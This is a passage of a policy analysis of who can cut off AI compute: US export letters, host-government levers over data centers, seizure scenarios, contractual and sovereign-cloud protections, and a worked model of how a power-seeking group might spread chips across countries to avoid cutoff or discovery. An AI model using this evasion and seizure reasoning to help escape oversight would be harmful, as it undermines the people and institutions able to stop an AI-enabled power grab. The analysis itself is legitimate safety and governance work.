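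The government required a licence for foreigners, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply in time only by shutting out everyone. Nothing in the published letters suggests that officials could switch off the models themselves or had a legal power to stop Americans from using them. The documents therefore support a narrower claim than the Fortune headline on Roytburg (2026), *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, which warned investors that "The government can shut it down". The difference hardly mattered to customers, who all lost access to Fable, a product Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

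The legal basis was weak. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about foreign military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but his order covered every foreign national. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that using a model doesn't release the technology behind it, since users never see the weights or the source code. The government's best reply may be distillation, in which somebody asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay responds that people can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States still exempt that version.

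Sanctions might not have provided a better basis. OFAC's measures against Russia already cover certain cloud services, but the emergency-powers law protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. That protection would probably matter less if OFAC named a particular power seeker and told a provider to stop renting them chips, because a rented chip looks much less like a publication.

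An American customer of Anthropic that has employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions a week later, before any court had ruled on whether he had the authority to impose them.

BIS could act so quickly partly because few people had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications. According to S&P Global, Kessler also said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't cooperate with the government before a release.

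BIS could try sending a similar letter to a cloud company, telling it to stop renting chips to a foreign group seeking power. The legal objection would be at least as strong, given the opinions BIS has published since 2009, but the provider would probably obey the letter before disputing it, as Anthropic did. Eighteen days without compute could ruin a coup even if a judge later ruled the order unlawful. An administration could also misuse this method to deprive its opponents of AI. It could send a private letter to their supplier, which might cut off everyone because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign.

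### How quickly the rules change

Anyone who builds a data center abroad has to guess what the rules will be when it opens. American policy on foreign AI compute has changed repeatedly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it won't enforce the rule |
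| November 2025 | Commerce licenses chips for the UAE, with security conditions |
| July 2026 | The UAE no longer needs licences |
| November 2026 | BIS limits renting to Chinese companies worldwide and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

All of this happened within 22 months. Just Security estimates that the UAE took about that long, on average, to connect a 100-megawatt data center before the war with Iran.

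On 20 November 2026, the day after the new BIS rule took effect, Trump said he would stop American companies from building data centers overseas or impose a "tremendous tax" on those that did. Only days earlier, in announcing its rule, BIS had said that the United States was committed to promoting American technology around the world. Trump's idea may come to nothing. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, notes that Trump hadn't yet discussed it with his officials and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

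Trump's threatened tax on new data centers abroad wouldn't switch off any existing machines, but it could weaken American control in the long run. If American companies stopped building abroad, foreign customers would rent more of their compute from local providers, and Washington can't give orders to those providers as easily as it can to Microsoft or Oracle.

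## What can a host government do to a data center on its soil?

A host government can send its police to any data center on its soil, including one run by a local company that would ignore orders from Washington. It also has authority over the electricity supply, the cables and foreign engineers' right to live in the country. The table lists its main options, roughly from mildest to most severe. The times are estimates for a site that is already running.

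| Lever | How fast it works | What it costs the host |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse permits and visas | Days for an engineer's visa, months or years for a building permit | Little at first, but future investors may hesitate |
| Cut the electricity | Minutes, or a day or two if backup generators have fuel | Lost power sales, and any local services that use the site |
| Cut the network links | Minutes to hours | Disruption for others who share the cables |
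| Give orders to local staff | Hours to days | Skilled people leave, and companies move sensitive work abroad |
| Enter and inspect | Hours | Other tenants lose trust in the site |
| Requisition the site | A day on paper, weeks in practice | Lawsuits and foreign retaliation |
| Seize the site | A day to occupy it, weeks or months to use it | Sanctions, no new chips, and claims for compensation |

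Building permits mostly affect growth, since a provider that can't build a new hall still has its old ones. Visas could affect a running site sooner. Most people living in the UAE, for example, are foreigners who need residence permits. Where a site relies on foreign engineers, the government could remove many of them within days, and faulty machines would then wait longer for repair.

A power cut would cost the host much less than it cost the companies using the site. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* estimates that the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 500,000 per gigawatt. Suppose that electricity sells for 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and that a chip rents for $5 an hour, which is cheap by 2026 standards. For each day that a one-gigawatt cluster was off:

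- Lost electricity sales: 24 million kilowatt-hours × $0.07 ≈ $1.7 million
- Lost chip rental: 500,000 chips × $5 × 24 hours = $60 million

A host that cut the power would also lose rent if a national company owned the buildings, as in Abu Dhabi. Even so, the host can put pressure on a provider by threatening a power cut, at little loss to itself.

Egypt's government showed in 2011 how quickly officials can cut network links. During mass protests, it had the country's main internet providers disconnect shortly after midnight on 28 January, and most of Egypt was offline within about half an hour. The shutdown lasted five days and cost the economy about $90 million, by an OECD estimate. One smaller provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online several days longer. Cutting off one data center would do far less damage, because officials would only have to disconnect the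 cables serving it.

Threatening local staff can work even when a foreign headquarters makes the decision. In September 2021, according to the Washington Post, Russian security agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow. They told her she had 24 hours to get an opposition voting app removed or she would go to prison, and Google took the app down.

When police raid a data center, they may also affect customers they aren't investigating. In 2006, Swedish police raided a Stockholm host to shut down The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. They also took other customers' servers, and The Pirate Bay was back online in three days.

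Requisition and seizure are the strongest powers a host government has over a data center. After a requisition, the owner keeps legal title but officials decide what happens to the property. In a seizure, the government takes the property itself.

### Who owns, builds and runs the Abu Dhabi campus

The owner of Stargate UAE, a data center in Abu Dhabi, is hard to separate from the government. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, reports that G42 owns and pays for the site, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The same few people could therefore decide whether to lock the doors, cut the power or send in the police.

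Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. About 100,000 would go to G42 and 400,000 to American companies operating in the country. The U.S. Department of Commerce said at the time that the campus's compute would be reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The split may matter less now that Washington has stopped requiring licences for G42.

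It was also unclear who would own the American share. Just Security raised the possibility that G42, the UAE's national company, would own the whole cluster and give American companies an exclusive right to rent their part. The government could then use the chips by breaking the rental contracts, without seizing any foreign property.

The companies have published little about who may enter the rooms where the chips are. Khazna, G42's data center company, presumably needs its technicians to reach the power and cooling equipment, and the American operators need people to replace faulty servers. Chavez wrote in October 2025 that the details of operational governance were still pending.

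Microsoft's separate data centers in the UAE suggest one possible arrangement, in which G42 owns the buildings and Microsoft runs its own cloud inside them. Microsoft has considered adding a "vault within a vault", a second set of physical and digital barriers around the chips and model weights. Researchers who toured a G42 site in late 2024 for CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* found nothing to contradict the companies' claim that its security matched American commercial standards. But companies design such security mainly against thieves and hackers, and it wouldn't delay soldiers with the building owner's keys for long.

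Microsoft's agreement with G42 also provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. These terms could eventually get Microsoft some money, but an arbitrator has no means of removing soldiers who have occupied a data center.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. Amazon and Humain are building an "AI Zone" for more than $5 billion. Amazon will run the cloud software there, so it could presumably suspend accounts.

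Humain is expected to own and operate its "AI factories" itself, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips. The Saudi government would not need to seize these sites, and no American provider could switch them off. In September 2026, Humain still planned more than six gigawatts of capacity despite the war with Iran, and wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's report on Gulf data centers (2026, in Arabic).

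### Would a host seize American chips?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that American companies shouldn't build their most important AI clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships. He warned that the hosts might steal model weights or seize the data centers when the race to build human-level AI became intense. He thought even an unspoken threat to do so would give them influence over the technology.

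Just Security suggested in 2025 that Gulf states might freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips if AI became important enough. Researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, an AI news publication, that model weights would be easier to steal abroad, partly because American intelligence agencies could do less to investigate and prevent theft there.

The main argument against seizure is that the host would lose too much. Soliman (2025), in *From Crude to Compute*, points out that Gulf states need American chips and expertise, and that China can't yet supply AI infrastructure at gigawatt scale. Soliman favours the partnership, but this point doesn't depend on his support for it. The UAE also hosts American troops at an air base near the campus, and would risk losing their protection if it seized American property during a regional war.

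It is unclear how long this dependence will last. Soliman himself thinks China may catch up within a few years. A Microsoft executive told CSIS's researchers that American technology could "lock" the UAE in because moving to another system would be difficult. The researchers were sceptical, since large AI companies have engineers who can adapt software to different chips, and G42 was already working with several chip makers.

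The reply also depends on the host expecting to need new chips later. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the host believes that whoever has the most compute over the next year or two will gain a lasting advantage. A ruler who believed this might accept never receiving another American chip.

### Does the host's bargaining power grow over time?

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, described a similar problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A foreign company deciding where to open a mine can choose among several countries, so governments offer it good terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it, so the government can demand higher taxes or part ownership, or take over the whole business. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms become out of date as power shifts to the host.

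*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews how well the theory has held up. The theory helped explain why developing countries took over so many foreign mines and oil fields in the 1970s, but even then some companies protected themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received nothing.

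The theory did worse in manufacturing. Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987) used data on 563 subsidiaries of American companies in 49 countries and found that hosts didn't generally gain power over manufacturers as they did over mining companies. Mexico's government was in its strongest position before foreign carmakers arrived, according to research that Eden and colleagues cite. Afterwards, local suppliers relied on the carmakers, and the government wanted the new technology that the carmakers had promised.

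Nobody can easily move an AI data center's buildings, its power plants or a hundred thousand installed chips. But the chips soon fall behind newer ones, so a host that wants to stay competitive needs regular deliveries from abroad.

We can use the UAE's preliminary deal to roughly estimate how much this matters. Suppose one host seizes all 500,000 chips after the first year. It receives no more, and 9% fail each year, the rate estimated earlier from Meta's training run. A second host keeps the deal, adds 100,000 chips of its own every year and can replace those that fail. Each year's chips are 40% faster than the previous year's, so speed doubles about every two years. The table gives each host's computing power as an equivalent number of first-year chips.

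| End of year | Host that seizes after year 1 | Host that keeps the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 455,000 | 240,000 |
| 3 | 414,000 | 436,000 |
| 4 | 377,000 | 710,000 |

The host that seized the chips would be ahead for almost two years and would then fall further and further behind. If it waited until the end of the third year, when the site held more chips, its lead would last about three years. On these assumptions Vernon was partly right, because the temptation grows as the site fills, but the gain is still temporary. It is also smaller than it appears in the table, since a host that kept the deal could probably also rent some of the American companies' chips.

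Vernon's theory also assumes that the foreign investor pays for the part that can't move. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is paying for the buildings, which would be worth much less without a supply of chips. That gives the United States some power over the UAE once construction is finished. But Gulf investors have also invested heavily in American AI companies, and Chavez warns that this could pull those companies towards their investors' priorities. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was one of the first four funders of OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States. OpenAI might be reluctant to confront a government whose money it needed.

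### How the Dutch intervened at Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and electronics, not AI chips. It is based in the Netherlands and owned by a Chinese company, Wingtech. The United States put Wingtech on an export blacklist in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it announced that the restrictions would extend to Nexperia and other companies mostly owned by blacklisted firms.

The next day the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. He accused Nexperia's chief executive of improperly moving money, technology and other assets abroad. *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute* (Mishra, 2025) reports that the order barred the company for a year from moving parts of the business, dismissing executives or making other major decisions without the government's consent. The minister could also block or reverse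 harmful decisions while normal production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

The day after the order, members of Nexperia's own board petitioned a court, which acted that same day, according to the law firm CMS. It suspended the chief executive, appointed an independent director and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. Wingtech's subsidiary still owned the shares but had lost its majority of the votes. The Chinese owner thus lost control of the headquarters in about a day. The Dutch government (2025) says the court acted independently.

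China retaliated on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries and distributors from exporting certain products, according to Caixin Global (2025). The ban did serious damage because Nexperia makes components in Europe and sends them to China for finishing, according to the German broadcaster DW. About 70% of its shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan, a manager at the Chinese business said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). By mid-October, European carmakers feared that production could stop within a month, according to Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025).

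China began to ease its export curbs after a meeting between President Trump and President Xi. The Star's *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025) reported that China exempted chips for civilian use on 9 November. Ten days later the Dutch minister suspended his order, which had been in force for seven weeks, and called the suspension a constructive step.

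The court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* described a rift between the company's Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia, which had severely disrupted production. The Chinese business found other sources for some of the parts it had been getting from Europe. A Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and the equipment maker ITEC, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026).

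By November 2026 Wingtech controlled Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries, while officials appointed by the Dutch court ran the rest of the company and looked for new investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court had ordered Wingtech to stop interfering, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China.

A government that took over an AI data center would be better placed than the Dutch were with Nexperia, because the whole facility would be on its own soil. Retaliation would also take longer to hurt, since installed AI chips can work for years, while carmakers use up Nexperia's chips every day. But the Dutch were acting against one owner whose home state controlled one important stage of production. A host that seized an American cluster would anger the country that designs most of the world's AI chips,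 and would probably face financial sanctions within days.

### What could a host do with seized chips?

To get the weights, officials would have to act before the provider locked them out. A provider that expected a seizure could stop the machines and lock its storage within minutes or hours. To prevent that, officials could cut the outside cables before entering the building. The machines might then keep running on their last settings, with the weights still in the chips' memory, and skilled technicians could try to copy the weights. If somebody switched the machines off, officials would have only the disks, which the provider might have encrypted with keys kept abroad.

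The chips would be useful even without the weights, but to use them the host would need its own control software, engineers who could run a large cluster, and an open-weight model. A country with a company like G42 already has many of the people it would need. A country that had left everything to a foreign provider might need months and would have to hire experts willing to risk American sanctions.

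The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold about 100,000 chips at Just Security's ratio of chips to power. If each chip ran only 5 to 50 agents, the earlier estimate for older chips, a host with a site that size could run between 500,000 and 5 million agents. That could be enough to do much of a government's office work. Such a site would be less useful for building the world's best model, because American developers would have far more compute and would keep adding to it.

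The host could also sell the chips, or rent them to companies that can't legally buy them. Pilz mentioned that a Gulf host could help China even if the chips never left the country, by giving Chinese companies remote access or by training models and sending those companies the results. A host that had already lost American support would have less reason to refuse such deals.

### When the host protects the group

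A host can use the same powers to help a group that other governments want to stop. It can ignore foreign court orders, refuse to extradite the group's leaders, guard the building and guarantee its electricity. This works best if a local company runs the machines, since an American provider could still close the group's account from abroad.

The host would probably want something in return, such as money, a share of the compute or a copy of the group's weights. Vernon's theory fits this arrangement well. The group can ask several governments for offers before it moves, but once its chips are installed, it can't easily leave, and the host can demand more or trade the group away. Syria sheltered Abdullah Öcalan, leader of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, for almost two decades, then made him leave in October 1998 after Turkey threatened to attack. A group that depended on a data center would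 be even easier for its host to give up, because the host could expel it and keep the chips.

The power seeker might be the host country's own ruler, such as a president who loses an election, refuses to leave and uses AI to replace the officials who won't obey. No one else in the country could order the utility to cut off the site's electricity or the police to enter it, so the president's opponents would need help from the foreign provider or its home state.

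Many governments could come to depend on foreign AI companies for everyday work. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, which handles services such as health care and licence renewals, is a collaboration between G42, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. A provider can limit such work by contract. Microsoft's deal reportedly forbids G42 to use its services or AI chips for surveillance, and there is no evidence that G42 has broken this rule. But a provider can enforce a rule only if it notices a breach, and Microsoft took about three years to notice one by Unit 8200.

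The president in this example could also try to lock the provider out by blocking its remote connections, while leaving the local network running and ordering the staff to stay at work. The AI might then keep serving the ministries for a while, but parts of it would probably start to fail as credentials expired, which happened to some of AWS's systems within a day in October 2025. The president would need local engineers to replace the provider's software before too much stopped working.

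If the president owned the chips and a national company ran them, the provider could not switch them off. The most immediate threat would then come from inside the country. Army officers who opposed the president could capture the data center or the substation that supplies it, much as plotters in earlier coups captured television stations.

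## Can a customer secure itself against being cut off?

A customer can ask its provider or the host government to promise not to interfere. Governments and some large companies have obtained such promises, but each promise binds only the party that makes it.

| Protection | Whom it binds | Who could still cut the customer off | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract that forbids suspension | The provider | Home state, host state, utilities | Israel reportedly has one with Google and Amazon |
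| A sovereign cloud, which local staff run under local law | The provider's foreign headquarters, at least in part | The local operator, the host state, perhaps the home state | AWS opened one in Germany in January 2026 |
| A disconnected cloud, which runs on the customer's premises without any link to the provider | Nobody, but the provider has no remote access | Whoever controls the building or its power | On sale |
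| A data embassy, which the host state agrees not to enter | The host state | Provider, home state | Estonia has one in Luxembourg |

### What ordinary customers agree to

Most customers accept a provider's standard terms, which give the provider a lot of freedom to cut them off. Under the agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June, the company can close an account for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can also suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer has seriously broken the agreement, poses a security risk to others, or could expose AWS to legal liability. A customer using AWS to run a coup would probably meet all three conditions.

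AWS may also close an account immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". Elsewhere in the agreement, AWS promises not to give a customer's content to a government unless the law or a binding order requires it, so the customer's files have more protection than its access to the machines. Under these terms, a call like the one Senator Lieberman's staff made about WikiLeaks might be enough to justify closing an account.

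Once cut off, the customer could do little about it. AWS normally gives customers 30 days to retrieve their files after an account closes, but it doesn't promise this if it closed the account over a breach of contract or at a government's request. It accepts no liability for its services being unavailable. For most other claims, it will pay no more than the customer spent on the service in the previous 12 months.

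The terms Google Cloud (2025) published in October give a customer who breaks the usage policy 24 hours to correct the problem. But Google can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes the law requires this, or if the customer breaches a separate list of restrictions. That list includes a ban on violating the usage policy, so the terms, read literally, let Google skip the 24 hours for any violation. Suspension also shuts down running programs, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. In September, ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reported that Google had added grounds for suspension.

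Large customers can negotiate better terms, as Anthropic did with its equipment leases. Google's online terms don't apply to a customer that has signed a separate agreement with the company. A group renting a thousand chips would have much less bargaining power.

### Israel's contract with Google and Amazon

The strongest protection that journalists have reported is in Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud and AI services to the Israeli government since 2021. The Guardian investigation *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their usual terms of service, and that they would face financial penalties and legal action for doing so. An Israeli Finance Ministry lawyer said much the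 same in 2021, when reporters asked whether boycott pressure could lead the companies to shut down their services.

The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* draws on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. It reports that Israel added these controls because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the West Bank and Gaza.

Israel's other unusual demand was that the companies alert it if a foreign court or investigator ordered them to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret. They would do so through signals hidden in payments to the Israeli government. This wouldn't prevent a cutoff, but it could warn Israel that a foreign authority was interested in its data.

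Google told the Guardian that it was "categorically wrong" to suggest it would evade its legal obligations, and said its terms of service and usage policy governed the contract. This is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspension, but the contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Google was relying on a clause that the reporters didn't describe. Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality duties in binding orders.

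A more recent case may show how Amazon treats the contract. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 to use Amazon's facial recognition service. The photographs went to a data center near Tel Aviv, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* notes that Amazon had opened its Israeli data centers in 2023 under Nimbus. AWS replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Microsoft, by contrast, first responded to the reports about Unit 8200 by ordering a review. This is only weak evidence that the clause restrains Amazon, since providers often say they can't see customers' work and Amazon might have answered the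 same way without Nimbus.

Even if the clause is as strong as reported, it limits only Google's and Amazon's own decisions, not the US government's. If an American president sanctioned a government with a similar contract, executives who knowingly kept serving that government could face up to 20 years in prison. Breaking the contract would cost their companies money, but most executives would presumably do that rather than risk prison.

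A ban on suspending service can also protect a leader who abuses power. A government might want the ban for good reasons, such as keeping hospitals and tax offices running during a foreign boycott. But if its prime minister later cancelled an election and used the same cloud to track opponents, the provider would have to keep providing service or pay for stopping.

### Clouds that can run without their parent company

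European governments worry more about an order from the US government than about a provider's own rules. American companies have responded by offering sovereign clouds, which keep a customer's data and the people who run the machines inside Europe.

Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes the most ambitious of these. The first site is in Brandenburg, Germany, and only EU residents operate it. Its permissions and billing systems are also in the EU, whereas AWS's ordinary regions partly depend on Virginia. Amazon says the sovereign cloud could run "indefinitely" if it lost contact with the rest of the world. In exceptional cases, its European staff could use a copy of the source code to maintain the software. Turner reported for the technology news site Digit that AWS has also said the cloud could continue if the United States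 imposed restrictions.

Those are good technical protections against a broken connection, but they are less reliable against an order to the owner, because Amazon still owns the German companies that run the cloud. If the US government told Amazon to drop a European customer, Amazon's American executives could pass the instruction on to the German managing directors, who are EU citizens with a duty to obey European law and act in the sovereign cloud's interest. The directors might refuse, but this hasn't been tested, and European law wouldn't always give them grounds to. The EU's "blocking statute", which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, covers only a short list of measures, mainly on Cuba and Iran. Amazon employees also hold three of the five seats on the advisory board.

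The German directors could still suspend a European tenant's account, or a German court could order them to.

In April 2025, Microsoft made a different kind of promise. Brad Smith said the company would go to court to fight any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. Microsoft would also keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to take over if it lost in court. Microsoft promised to contest an order, but not to disobey it. The promise also concerns Microsoft's European cloud operations as a whole, so it might not help a single customer under US sanctions.

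On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. According to Heise's *Not sovereign*, the senators asked whether he could guarantee that data Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys supplies for French schools and town halls, would never go to the American government without French approval. Carniaux said he could not, but that this had never happened. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reported that he and a colleague repeated Microsoft's position that it would challenge an American demand for such data.

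Carniaux's answer was about handing over data and doesn't settle whether Microsoft would stop a service, though some writers have treated it as if it did. The same reasoning still applies, because an American company has to obey a valid American order of either kind. In one respect, a customer is worse protected against a cutoff. BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle* lists Microsoft's promises for its Sovereign Public Cloud, which include European control over access, and encryption that customers fully control. If only the customer has the keys, Microsoft can't hand over readable data, but it can still stop the machines.

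Customers can also get Microsoft's software through local companies, which makes them less dependent on Microsoft. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, offers the software from its own data centers in France, and Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of SAP, has a similar role in Germany. An American order to Microsoft would not directly stop either company's machines, but both would eventually need updates from Microsoft.

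A disconnected cloud, often called "air-gapped", gives the customer the most independence. Microsoft and Google both sell versions of their cloud software that run on machines at the customer's site with no connection to the company or the public internet. The control plane is on site too, so the provider can't suspend the account remotely. Google offers its Gemini models in this form. A government that bought such a system would have a leading company's model and the machines to run it, and Google couldn't switch off either remotely. Google could stop sending new models and security fixes, but the effect would be gradual, as it would be for a chip owner who lost the manufacturer's support.

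By the earlier estimate, a ruler who wanted to replace a civil service with a million AI officials would need a disconnected system with between 20,000 and 200,000 chips. Disconnected systems mostly serve armies, intelligence agencies and other organisations that handle secrets, which can do a lot with far fewer chips. A ruler could presumably order a much larger system, but the provider would know about the order, and the United States could block the chips before delivery.

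The AWS sovereign cloud is also small by the standards of the leading AI developers. Amazon plans to spend more than €7.8 billion on it in Germany, roughly what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX for three months of compute. Much of that money will go on databases, storage and other ordinary services.

### Data embassies

Contracts and sovereign clouds do not stop the host state from sending in the police, so a customer who wants that protection needs a promise from that state. A data embassy is a data center in one country that is under the legal control of another. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the first one to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg.

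Estonia runs most of its government online and worries about invasion by Russia, so it keeps copies of its most important records, such as those of land ownership, on its own servers in a Luxembourg data center. The international law that protects ordinary embassies was not written to cover server rooms, so the two countries signed a separate treaty. It bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the rooms without Estonia's permission and makes the equipment immune from search and seizure. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

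These agreements protect backups, not large AI clusters. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a much broader proposal, the draft Global AI Hub Law. It would allow private data centers to host a foreign entity's data, software and infrastructure under foreign law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The law would create three types of hub. In the type closest to Estonia's arrangement, a "guest country" would be the sole operator, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025).

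O'Connell, in *KSA*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird, writes that the draft could benefit technology providers as well as foreign governments. He adds that the draft mentions AI only in its title and otherwise refers to "advanced technologies", so it could cover ordinary cloud services as well as AI clusters. Analysts quoted by Computer Weekly in May 2025 thought embassy status would help Saudi Arabia obtain American AI chips, which were then hard to get. The kingdom was planning to install several hundred thousand of them within five years.

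So the Saudi law could cover AI compute at scale, but it isn't known to be in force. The consultation on the draft closed in May 2025, and Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* forecast a final text in early 2026. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) reported that the draft was still under review in June 2026. The UAE is no further along. CSIS describes both countries' "digital embassies" as proposals, and a February 2025 agreement between the UAE and France committed those two countries only to explore the idea.

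A data embassy would also give the guest country power, which may not be what the tenant wants. If the United States became a guest country in Saudi Arabia, American law would apply inside the hub. This would reduce the risk to a tenant there from the Saudi police but increase the risk from American courts.

The host could also break its promise. Diplomatic law has protected embassies from police raids for centuries, and governments nearly always respect it because they have their own embassies abroad. But in April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president, Jorge Glas. Mexico cut diplomatic relations and sued Ecuador at the International Court of Justice, but Glas still went to prison. A host that wanted half a million AI chips would have a much stronger motive to break its promise than Ecuador had.

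### Who can get these promises?

States can protect themselves with large contracts, treaties and, often, control of the land that the data center stands on. Israel is both the customer and the host for the Nimbus data centers on its territory, so it could send soldiers to guard the machines if Google or Amazon tried to remove them. A large AI company can negotiate long leases and penalties for cancellation, but it would need a friendly government to sign a treaty for it, and that government would then have a say in what happened inside the data center.

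A private group would mostly have to accept the standard terms. It could buy a disconnected system if a provider agreed to sell it one, but that would not protect it from the police in its own country.

Officers plotting against their own government could not rely on the army's contract, even if it forbids the provider to suspend the army, because the customer is the state. Their superiors could ask the provider to close the plotters' accounts, and the provider would be following its customer's instructions.

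If the plotters took over the ministry that signed the contract, they would claim to be the customer, and the government they had overthrown might do the same. A dispute over Venezuelan gold suggests how such competing claims could be settled. Nicolás Maduro's government wanted to withdraw gold worth more than $1 billion from the Bank of England, but Britain had recognised his rival, Juan Guaidó, as interim president. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British courts had to accept that recognition, although Maduro controlled the ministries in Caracas. If two governments claimed the same cloud account, an American provider would probably defer to the one Washington recognised. Estonia's data embassy also depends on recognition, since a government in exile would need Luxembourg to keep treating it as Estonia's government.

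A ruler who is in office and stays on illegally is in a much better position. Other countries often continue to recognise such a ruler for months or years, and during that time the ruler keeps control of the contracts and treaties. But even a ruler with a Nimbus-style contract, a data embassy abroad and a disconnected cloud at home would have no promise from the United States to keep supplying chips. Israel reportedly has the best contract of any customer, yet its AI chief, Erez Askal, warned in November 2026 about the risks of relying on foreign AI companies and called for independent data centers.

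## Does spreading compute across countries protect a group or expose it?

A group that can't get promises from every government and company it depends on could spread its compute across several countries, so that losing one site wouldn't stop its work. But each extra site gives another government, landlord and team of engineers a chance to find out what the group is doing.

### Four sites compared with one

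A small model shows how these risks combine. Its probabilities are made up for illustration, because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose a group needs 100,000 chips, and any site it uses has a 30% chance of being cut off before the attempt ends. If the group puts all the chips in one data center, it has a 70% chance of keeping its access.

Now suppose that it rents 50,000 chips in each of four countries, so any two sites are enough. If the cutoffs are independent, the group fails only when it loses three or four sites:

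- Chance of losing all four: 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%
- Chance of losing exactly three: 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 ≈ 7.6%
- Chance of keeping at least two: 100% − 0.8% − 7.6% ≈ 92%

This protection is expensive because the group rents twice as many chips as it needs. At late November 2026 rents, it would pay about $1.5 to $1.8 billion a month.

If the group instead puts 25,000 chips in each country and its work needs all of them, a cutoff in any one country stops the work. With a 70% chance of keeping each site, the group keeps all four only 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time, so using a single site would be much safer.

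Real cutoffs often have a common cause, meaning one decision or event that disables several sites at once, such as an order to the company that runs them all. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an event that would stop the group wherever its chips were:

- One site: 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%
- Four sites, any two enough: 0.92 × 0.7 ≈ 64%

Finally, suppose that each site adds a 10% chance that somebody discovers the plot and ends it everywhere, perhaps by having the leaders arrested. A group with one site stays hidden 90% of the time, and a group with four stays hidden 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time:

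- One site: 0.49 × 0.9 ≈ 44%
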